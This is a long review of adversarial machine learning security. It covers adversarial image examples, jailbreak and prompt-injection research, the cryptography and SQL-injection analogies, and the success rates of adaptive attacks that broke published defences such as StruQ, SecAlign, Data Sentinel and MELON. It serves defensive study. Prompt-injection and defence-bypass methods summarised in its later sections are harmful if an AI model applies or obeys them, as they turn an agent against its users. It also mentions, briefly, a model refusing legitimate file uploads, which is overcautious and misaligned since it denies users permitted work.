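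Attackers also face other defenses besides the model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, which mixed learned and hand-written rules. The top layers stopped attacks that relied on large numbers of attempts, and few events reached the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system did not respond immediately, so spammers got little of the feedback they needed to attack by trial and error.

Research papers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries to the model. The same study gives a reason to doubt that measure. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, the faster method may well cost less. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security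 conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The phishing samples were pages the detector could not classify confidently, so a page it confidently misclassified as legitimate would not have been among them. Victims may also fail to recognise a computed attack, or not report it. The team accepts that it cannot prove that real attackers never use gradients. Reports of any kind of attack are scarce. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, published in 2024, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 incidents.

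The finding has lasted mainly because later papers repeat it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no gradient attack on such a system has been confirmed. It also argues that such attacks are unlikely in practice because outsiders cannot see the detector's weights or query it freely, and because the measurements it uses depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one at a time. These reasons are plausible for intrusion detectors, but they do not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

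### Adversarial examples as a fact about learning

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier can be easy to fool because it has learned its task correctly. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns predict labels well but are so faint that a tiny change to the image reverses them, and a classifier that uses them will then misread the image. The paper therefore disputes the assumption behind the stop-sign debate that a misread image reveals a flaw in the model, much as an exploit reveals a flaw in a program.

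The paper makes this precise for a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, adjusted so that its average is zero.

- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label.
- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed δ for each image, that is, if the average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) is above zero.

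A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. To show that photographs contain such features, the team ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they picked a new label at random and changed the image very slightly, so that the classifier gave the new label.
3. They put the altered images and new labels into a new training set. To a person, this set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat" or "ship".
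4. They trained a fresh classifier on the new set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

If the small changes were meaningless noise, the fresh classifier should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The team also tried a harder version, in which a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so that every dog might be relabelled as a cat. A classifier that relied on the visible content would then learn consistently wrong answers and score close to zero.

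| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifiers had learned to recognise real dogs and ships from patterns that people could not see. In a companion experiment, the team rebuilt the training images so that they kept mainly the features a robust model uses. Ordinary training on these images then produced a much more robust classifier.

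This account also explains why an attack computed for one model often works on another. Two models trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns, even if their designs differ. The team trained five designs on the relabelled images, and attacks on the original model most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. In classical security, an exploit for one program seldom works on a competitor's program unless the two share code. The models share a weakness because of regularities in their data, not because of a programming mistake that a patch could remove.

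Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, with random labels, traces of the visible features can leak into the new training set and account for a small part of the accuracy. Another researcher constructed adversarial examples that do not use the faint patterns at all, so the 2019 explanation cannot cover every case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns should be called useful. The original evidence came from classifiers trained on labelled images, so the patterns might not help a system that learns in another way. The 2019 experiment is still good evidence that many adversarial examples come from the data, but the field has no complete explanation yet.

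The examples can still do harm, just as a burglar can exploit a property of glass as well as a badly made lock. But the likely remedy is different, because the defender has to specify during training which patterns people regard as legitimate, and that may reduce accuracy.

### Reasons to keep playing

The standard game is easier to justify without the stop-sign example. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Nicholas Carlini separated three possible goals for researchers: general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. Researchers interested in general robustness use attacks as tests and don't need a real attacker. Those interested in the worst possible attack need a mathematical definition of the worst case, which the game provides. Only robustness against practical attacks requires an attacker with a motive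 and a budget, and this is the goal that Gilmer and colleagues found missing. Carlini thought the field still had a chance there and asked for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

Comparing machines with people gives another reason. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and several colleagues, observes that a classifier can outperform people on ordinary images but do no better than random guessing after small changes to them. No person does so badly on the same images, although some adversarial examples can fool people in a hurry. This gap, which ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal, suggests that machines and people reach their answers in different ways.

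The game's other merit is that different laboratories can compare their scores. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of several strong attacks, and invites outsiders to submit better attacks designed for a particular defence. It has evaluated more than 120 models. *Initial Query*, on Carlini's website, reproduces the table from about 2024, with a 2023 model in first place. That model was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, and it classified 93.27% of ordinary images correctly and 71.07% under attack. It therefore misclassified about 7 images in 100 without any attack, and another 22 after a change within the limit.

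These figures are old enough that newer models may have passed them, but the overall judgement has not changed. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness to small changes as largely unsolved in the version published at a 2026 conference. The problem can be stated in two lines, but it is still open after more than a decade of work, and its rules leave out most of what a real attacker could do.

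### The same problem without the rules

Rando and colleagues consider the security problems of language models harder to define, solve and evaluate. In the image game, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the classifier's answer, but it isn't an attack because the right answer changes too. A small enough limit ε ensures that the right answer stays the same, so any new label is an error. Robustness within the limit is therefore necessary for security, but far from sufficient.

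Jailbreaks are not limited to small changes. The developer wants the model never to give instructions for a bomb, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write anything. Success is also hard to define. For example, if a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has gained nothing.

Solving the problem is harder for text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients give much less guidance. Researchers often search for an input that makes the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, as a stand-in for a harmful answer, but even this search is so inefficient that it is close to trying inputs at random. Automated attacks beat human ones on images, but people still find the strongest attacks on language models by hand, so a defender can't automatically generate the worst attack and train against it. The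 phishing contest had a similar result, but there the reason was that human expertise was good enough to win.

Evaluation is harder partly because another language model usually judges whether answers are harmful. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because both miss the same cases. Companies also change their models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test.

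Rando and colleagues answer several objections to their view. One is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than misread images, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while an image classifier must label cats, and nothing else, as "cat". They reply that a model can reveal the same knowledge in many ways, including through answers to a series of innocent questions. Another objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say the worst case has barely improved.

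The title overstates the case if making attacks harder work counts as progress. Anthropic's count of attack attempts per serious success, for example, is a usable measure of that work. But outsiders cannot inspect the system, so they cannot reproduce the count as they could a leaderboard score.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state in each paper whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration of a real security problem can be valuable without an exact definition of harm, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. For scientific work, they want small, exactly defined problems like the image game. For example, they suggest studying jailbreaks in which the attacker controls only a fixed-length prefix, but the field has largely avoided such restrictions.

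## Cryptography as a model for testing and proving defences

Cryptographers routinely work on the kind of small, exactly defined problems that Rando and colleagues want. They write down what an attacker may know and do, let the public attack each proposed cipher, and measure the strength of the ciphers that survive by the work needed to break them. Machine-learning researchers have adopted open designs and public attacks, but they have found no equivalent measure of strength.

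### How cryptographers come to trust a cipher

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret number that the sender and receiver share. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Designs leak because many people build and use the equipment. Replacing a leaked design is slow and expensive, but the two sides can easily replace a leaked key by agreeing on another number.

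Designers are poor judges of their own ciphers, because they would already have removed any weakness they could see. Cryptographers therefore publish a design and let others try to break it. In 1997 NIST invited proposals for a new standard cipher. Experts around the world attacked the fifteen candidates in public, and in 2000 NIST chose the one that became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

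A cipher's strength depends partly on the number of possible keys. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would try every 56-bit key, the length used in the previous US standard, in about 20 hours. It would need about 10¹⁹ years for 128-bit keys, although the longer key adds little work for the cipher's users. These figures assume that nobody knows a much faster method than trying keys. Nobody has proved that no such method exists for AES, but experts have searched for a long time without finding one.

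Cryptographers also define the attacker precisely. Evans (2019), in the lecture slides *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists the standard cases. The attacker may only be able to intercept encrypted messages, may be able to have messages of their choice encrypted, or may be able to have them decrypted. The attacker's computing power may grow only as a fixed power of the key length, which is far too slow to keep up with 2ⁿ. Under one strong definition, the defender succeeds if someone who has intercepted a message has no advantage over someone who has not. Evans asked whether machine learning could have threat models and proofs this exact. He described machine learning's position in 2019 as "Pre-Shannon", a phrase he credited to Carlini, which refers to the time before Claude Shannon gave cryptography its mathematical theory in the 1940s.

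### Open designs and broken defences

Machine learning adopted Kerckhoffs's principle in the form of the white-box attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave their attacker the model, its weights and the full design of the defence, and withheld only the random choices that some defences make while running. The test was fair because the researchers who proposed the defences tested had claimed security against this kind of attacker. Athalye and colleagues point out that it was also lopsided, because an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

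The results of such tests so far are as follows:

- In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly.
- In 2019, Carlini, in the talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), counted several hundred papers proposing defences and said that attackers had quickly broken most of them.
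- In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated all thirteen defences they examined.
- In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated twelve defences for language models, most of them in over 90% of attempts.

The 2020 result is in some ways the most discouraging, because by then researchers had changed how they tested. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many of these tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without fitting it to the new one. An attacker who knows a defence's design still has to think about how to exploit it, and no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Their inventors had all made their code available,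 and all but one group, which did not reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

Kerckhoffs's principle also explains part of the 2018 result. Seven of the nine defences deprived the attacker of useful gradients, which made the model's mistakes harder to find but did not remove them. The attacks broke only these seven, wholly or partly. The other two defences trained their models on adversarial examples. The better of them still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, a modest score, but the attacks did not contradict the claims made for it.

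Nasr and colleagues found that research on language models had gone backwards. Most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had been tested only against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so that the model does not lose track of it. This defence and a similar one let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list, but over 95% of adaptive attacks. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most effective filter let through 71% of adaptive attacks. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

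These percentages do not rank the defences, because the team followed each defence's own test procedure. They also do not measure how hard each defence was to break, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence works at all. A defence that takes every attacker a week of skilled effort to break would look the same in these results as one that takes an afternoon. The team accepts that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

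Nasr and colleagues also say that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. The same is true of AES, but AES has withstood decades of attack by experts, while most of these defences were broken by the first people who seriously tried.

### What did not carry over

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared machine-learning security to cryptography in an essay published in *IEEE Computer* in May 2020 and later on his blog, Schneier on Security, as *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The field reminded him of cryptography in the 1990s, when defences often failed soon after publication, and he expected it to settle down as cryptography had. But he added, "This analogy only goes so far", because machine learning has nothing like the same mathematical foundation. The defences broken in 2025 suggest that the field is taking longer to settle down than he hoped, and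 three things it lacks help to explain why.

A cipher concentrates its security in a short secret that its users can replace, but a model has no such part. Keeping the weights secret helps somewhat, but attackers can still send queries or develop an attack on a similar model, and a company whose weights leak cannot quickly replace them. Some designers have tried to add a secret. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed this defence in every case. An attacker can mislead a model without learning the hidden word, whereas reading an encrypted message requires the key or a flaw in the cipher.

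Attacks on another defence, MELON, show how much keeping its design secret helps. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions, since those actions must then come from the material it read. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew all about it succeeded 95%. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

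Some cryptographic schemes also rest on a hardness assumption. Their designers prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve efficiently for decades, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. None of the twelve defences had such a proof. A defence may still force an attacker to do a lot of computing, but Nasr and colleagues distinguish a few days of work on graphics processors, which an attacker can rent, from the difficulty of breaking a cipher. When machine-learning security does use hardness assumptions, they often favour the attacker, as in the limits that Ball and colleagues proved for filters and in proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

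Third, machine-learning security has no setting like key length, which increases the attacker's work exponentially and the defender's only slightly. A developer can train on more attacks, but nobody knows how much extra work each addition causes an attacker. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either, because the team's attacks got past them too. Anthropic's count of attack attempts per serious vulnerability does measure work, but only after people have carried out the attacks, whereas a cryptographer can choose the amount of work in advance.

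Schneier's essay draws another lesson from cryptography that has held up better. Attackers seldom break the mathematics of a cipher, because the software around it is easier to break. Someone who wants a machine to misread stop signs could likewise hack into it and swap the labels for "stop" and "45 mi/h", and making the model robust to altered images would not prevent this. This agrees with what Evtimov and colleagues found in deployed products. Schneier still thought attacks on the model itself mattered, partly because they might be easier to carry out at scale than break-ins. Someone who can break a cipher can read a whole country's intercepted messages, while a hacker has to break into computers one at a time. He placed attacks on models somewhere between the two in scale.

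### Success after repeated attempts

The lack of a setting that makes attacks harder is clearest when an attacker can keep trying. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so 100 different guesses find it with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁷. That is a hundred times the probability for one guess, but still negligible.

For language models, the closest figures come from prompt-injection tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that measures how often attackers succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rates were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. The benchmark has one score for instructions hidden in outside material and another that also covers direct attacks and jailbreaks, and it is unclear which score these figures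 represent.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent. An attack that resembles a failed one will probably fail too, and some situations may resist every attack in the collection. For illustration, if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the situations and no chance in the other 37%, the success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't show that a third of the situations were safe.

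The gap slightly favours the defender, because repeated attempts gain an attacker less than simple multiplication suggests. But it also makes the single-attempt success rate a poor guide to risk. In the invented example, the average is only 4.7%, yet an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed in most situations. Anthropic expects determined attackers with time to study particular weaknesses to do better than the benchmark figures.

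Later tests show the same pattern. The newer figures below are Anthropic's from July 2026, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the result we would expect if the attempts were independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
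| Claude Opus 4.5, coding, adaptive attacker | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The 4.7% and 0.2% figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, reports that Anthropic developed the newer benchmark with Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States because Claude models had nearly reached the limit of what the old one could measure. On a single test, however, the success rate within 15 attempts fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

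Even an attack success rate of zero may depend more on the attacker's strength than on the model's security. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer through its screen and reasoned at length before acting, an adaptive attacker failed in all 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The newer model may have been weaker in this setting, or the attacks may have improved.

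A 0.2% success rate equals the chance of guessing a secret with 500 possible values, or a key of about nine bits, in one try. A four-digit bank PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but it protects the account because the card stops working after a few wrong guesses. A limit on attempts is harder to enforce against prompt injection. As Anthropic points out, one hostile text on a public web page can reach any agent that reads the page, so the attacker's attempts may be spread over thousands of users, none of whom sees more than one.

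### Proofs for small changes

For images, researchers have gone further and proved that some attacks must fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned any image classifier f into a new classifier g that comes with a guarantee. (This is Jeremy Cohen, not the Cohen who studied viruses.) The new classifier works as follows:

1. It makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.
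2. The original classifier f labels every noisy copy.
3. The label that occurs most often is g's answer.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the image with an ℓ2 size below R can alter g's answer, where

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. This covers a change of about 5 steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixel values.

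The guarantee holds because the noise is much larger than the attack. A change δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of it still overlaps the old cloud and only a limited share of the votes can change. With two classes, the top label keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ / σ) of the votes, even if f is the worst possible classifier with the same starting probabilities. In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves the top label with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%, a tie. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

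This proof is stronger than most cryptographic proofs in one respect, because it needs no hardness assumption and so holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model. But it covers only a small neighbourhood of each image, whereas a cryptographic proof usually covers any message the attacker sends. The one-pixel shift of a black-and-white picture described earlier has an ℓ2 size of 5.7, almost nine times the radius in the example. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object can also easily fall outside the radius. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and some have proved negative results about the method.

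Wider guarantees also cost accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, where the classifier has to choose among 1,000 categories.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. The certificate itself can be false, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Estimating it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and left up to a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. In everyday use the system would take fewer samples and decline to answer when the vote was close. An attacker can exploit this by pushing images towards a tie, so that the system often gives no answer.

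A developer can choose the radius in advance, as with key length, but increasing it at a fixed σ exponentially increases the defender's work rather than the attacker's. Even if f gives the same label to every noisy copy, certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 samples, and by the same formula 5σ takes more than 20 million. Raising σ gives a larger radius for the same number of samples, but the noise hides more of the picture, which is why accuracy decreases down the table.

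Applying the method to prompts would require a measure of distance under which nearby prompts should get the same answer. The size of an edit is not such a measure, because adding or removing the word "not" can reverse a request and a complete rewording can leave its meaning unchanged.

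## SQL injection as a model for prompt injection

In SQL injection, text typed into a web page changes a command to a database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, a standard precaution which guarantees that nothing a visitor types can change the command, however long or clever it is. This guarantee is much broader than that of randomised smoothing, which ensures only that a small enough change to an image can't alter the answer. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and the name has encouraged people to look for a similar precaution for language models.

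### How data turns into a command

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. A library's website might use this query to find books by an author whose name a visitor has typed:

```
SELECT title FROM books
WHERE author = 'Austen'
```

The first line selects titles from the table of books, and the second limits the search to one author. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. A careless program builds the query by joining the text up to the first quotation mark, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. This works for Austen, but the apostrophe in O'Brien ends the name after the letter O, so the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker can deliberately enter text that ends the name early and continues with a new command, such as one that deletes the table.

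A parameterised query leaves a gap for the name:

```
SELECT title FROM books
WHERE author = ?
```

The program sends the query and the name separately, and the database handles them in this order:

1. It parses the query, which means working out its grammatical structure. Here, the structure is a search of one table with one condition, which compares the author column with a value that is still missing.
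2. It fixes this structure.
3. It puts the name into the gap and runs the search.

The database finishes parsing the query before the name arrives, so it treats an apostrophe as just another character. If a visitor types a valid command to delete the table, the database looks for an author with that name and finds no books. Some database drivers instead insert the name into the query themselves, after marking any special characters so that the parser reads them as ordinary text. Both methods depend on SQL's strict grammar. Kellogg (2024) points out in *Application Phishing* that this grammar determines what can come next at each point in a query. English has no such rules for distinguishing a request from a quotation of one.

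### How prompt injection got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation if the text contained instructions to do something else. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". His *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) compared it to SQL injection because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, as the careless library program does. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) repeated the comparison within days.

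Others had noticed the problem earlier. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report to 3 May 2022. McHugh, who works at Preamble, writes in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) that the company called the vulnerability "command injection". Willison credits a Twitter user with first using the term "prompt injection", on 13 May, also by analogy with SQL injection.

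Willison hoped at first that the remedy for SQL injection would also work for prompt injection. He wanted to send GPT-3 an instruction and separate blocks of data, and have it treat the two differently. A reader replied that one version of GPT-3 already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but still followed instructions hidden in the input. In April 2023, Willison added a note that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing kinds of language model.

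Within days of the original post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. He quoted another engineer's explanation that SQL injection results from an error in syntax and can be fixed by correcting it, whereas a prompt has no formal syntax to correct. Willison added that developers would have to rebuild their defences almost from scratch for every new model, because nobody could tell how it would interpret old prompts.

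Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, said that the name "prompt injection" confused people who had never heard of SQL injection. They assumed it meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot, which he calls jailbreaking. The original meaning requires trusted and untrusted text in the same prompt. He also used the comparison to set a standard for defences. If protection against SQL injection had worked only 99% of the time, he said, attackers would have emptied everyone's bank accounts decades ago.

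### Other systems that mixed instructions with data

SQL injection is one of several attacks on systems that carry instructions and data through the same channel. For part of the twentieth century, American long-distance telephone exchanges signalled to each other with tones on the same lines that carried callers' voices. Anyone who could produce the right tones could control the equipment and make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to separate lines that callers could not reach.

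Websites had a similar problem with cross-site scripting. A visitor posts a comment that contains code, the site includes the comment in its page, and other visitors' browsers run the code. The usual remedy is to encode the comment so that browsers display the code as text.

In a buffer overflow, a program copies an input into a memory space too small for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to place instructions that the processor then runs. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) considers this the closest parallel to prompt injection, since ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. It traces the problem to the 1970s and describes roughly three decades of partial remedies, including checks on input length, a method of detecting overwritten memory (1998),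 random placement of programs in memory, and processors that refuse to run anything from memory marked as data (2003). Programming languages that prevent the error altogether also came into wide use.

This history suggests that developers should expect to combine several partial remedies. But some remedies for buffer overflows work every time. A processor with the 2003 feature never runs code from a marked region, while a language model trained to ignore instructions in a document does so usually but not always.

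### Measuring and training the separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), by Egor Zverev and colleagues, introduced a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. The test uses short extra instructions, called probes, each with an answer that is easy to recognise. Willison, in *sep dataset*, quotes one that asks for the name of the river that runs through London. If "Thames" appears in the output, the model has followed the probe. The researchers place each probe once among the instructions, where the model should follow it, and once in the data, where it should not. The separation score is

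separation = (probes followed as instructions but not as data) / (probes followed as instructions).

Suppose a model follows 800 of 1,000 probes placed among the instructions, and 320 of those 800 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 480 / 800, or 60%. Its utility score, the share of probes it follows when they are among the instructions, is 80%. The utility score matters because a model could score well on separation while failing to follow most instructions.

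None of the models in the study reliably separated instructions from data, and neither better prompts nor additional training solved the problem. An early version of the paper suggested that stronger models such as GPT-4 might score lower than weaker ones, presumably because they are better at spotting a short instruction in a long text. The probes are harmless and are not written to deceive, so a high score would not show that a model can resist an attacker. A low score is more informative because it means the model follows stray instructions even when nobody has tried to make them persuasive.

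Several groups have trained models to resist prompt injection. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system prompt outranks the user's messages, and both outrank text from web pages and tools. They trained a model on examples of conflicts between ranks so that it learned to obey the higher-ranked text. Attackers who adapt their methods to models trained this way still often succeed.

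StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closer to the parameterised query. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes it as separate channels for the prompt and the data, combined with a model trained to obey only the prompt. The software marks the channels with reserved symbols and removes those symbols from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. Some training examples have instructions planted in the data, and the model learns to ignore them. But both channels still end up in one context, and only the training makes the model treat them differently. Attackers who knew how StruQ worked got past it.

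SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, changed the training. Each example with a planted instruction comes with two answers, one that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the planted one. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Meta later released open models with this kind of training. Nasr and colleagues broke both StruQ and a Meta version of SecAlign in their adaptive tests.

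Most companies that build on language models can't use these defences, because they pay to use a model they can't retrain. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on software that screens job applications, says that training models to separate instructions from data provides the strongest evidence that separate channels work, but it looks for methods that developers can apply without access to the model.

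### The argument that no complete fix exists

In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director at the centre, warned against the comparison. Many security specialists with experience of web applications assumed the two problems were alike, according to the article. David C considered this dangerous because it leads them to expect a complete fix.

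Parameterised queries work because they enforce a real difference between instructions, which the database engine carries out, and data, which it stores or uses in a query. Successful remedies for cross-site scripting and buffer overflows also enforce a real difference between instructions and data. A language model has no such built-in difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects that training a model to prefer its instructions, or marking which text is data, will make attacks less likely but may never end them.

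The practical advice is therefore to limit the harm a successful injection can do, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. David C also warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many website owners had adopted SQL without dealing with the problem. Companies are now adding language models to their products in the same way, but prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query that they could adopt later.

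The warning is sound, but the point about the next token does not rule out adding a distinction between instructions and data. A computer's memory has no built-in distinction either, since it contains only numbers and nothing in a number shows which of the two it is. Engineers still built processors that mark regions of memory and block code from running in some of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model will follow an added distinction.

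### Who the model takes to be speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this distinction inside existing models. Chat software wraps each piece of text in tags that show its source, or role, which may be the system prompt, the user, a tool, the model's private reasoning or its earlier answers. The model is supposed to use these tags to judge how much authority each piece has.

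The team built linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's final filter, to estimate which role a model has internally assigned to a piece of text. (These probes are measuring instruments, unlike those in the separation test.) They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in all five kinds of tag and trained the probes to identify the tag from the model's internal calculations. Since the text was the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

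They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening and found that the model identified its reasoning by how it sounded, not by its tags. The average probability that the probes assigned to the reasoning text being reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. In that last case, the probability that the same text came from the user was only 2%.

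The effect also appeared outside reasoning. In 200 real conversations, the team relabelled users' messages as tool output, because prompt injection usually involves text that resembles a user's message but comes from a tool. On four open models, the probability that a message came from the user remained between 76% and 88%, though it should have fallen to about zero if tags determined the role. The probability that it came from a tool never exceeded 20%. A database, by contrast, treats a search term as a search term even when it looks exactly like a command.

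These measurements also predicted whether attacks would work, before the model had written anything. The team placed the same command to upload a secret file in 212 different settings and made 1,000 attempts on an agent. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the model took the command for the user's words. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. In another experiment, the team reworded attacks to make the same argument without sounding like a trusted source, which reduced their success rate from 61% to 10%.

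Ye and colleagues conclude that models which do well on standard tests have mostly learned to recognise known attacks. Such a model might refuse every request to upload a file, including legitimate ones. If it could reliably tell where a request came from, it could ignore one from a web page and carry out the same request from its user.

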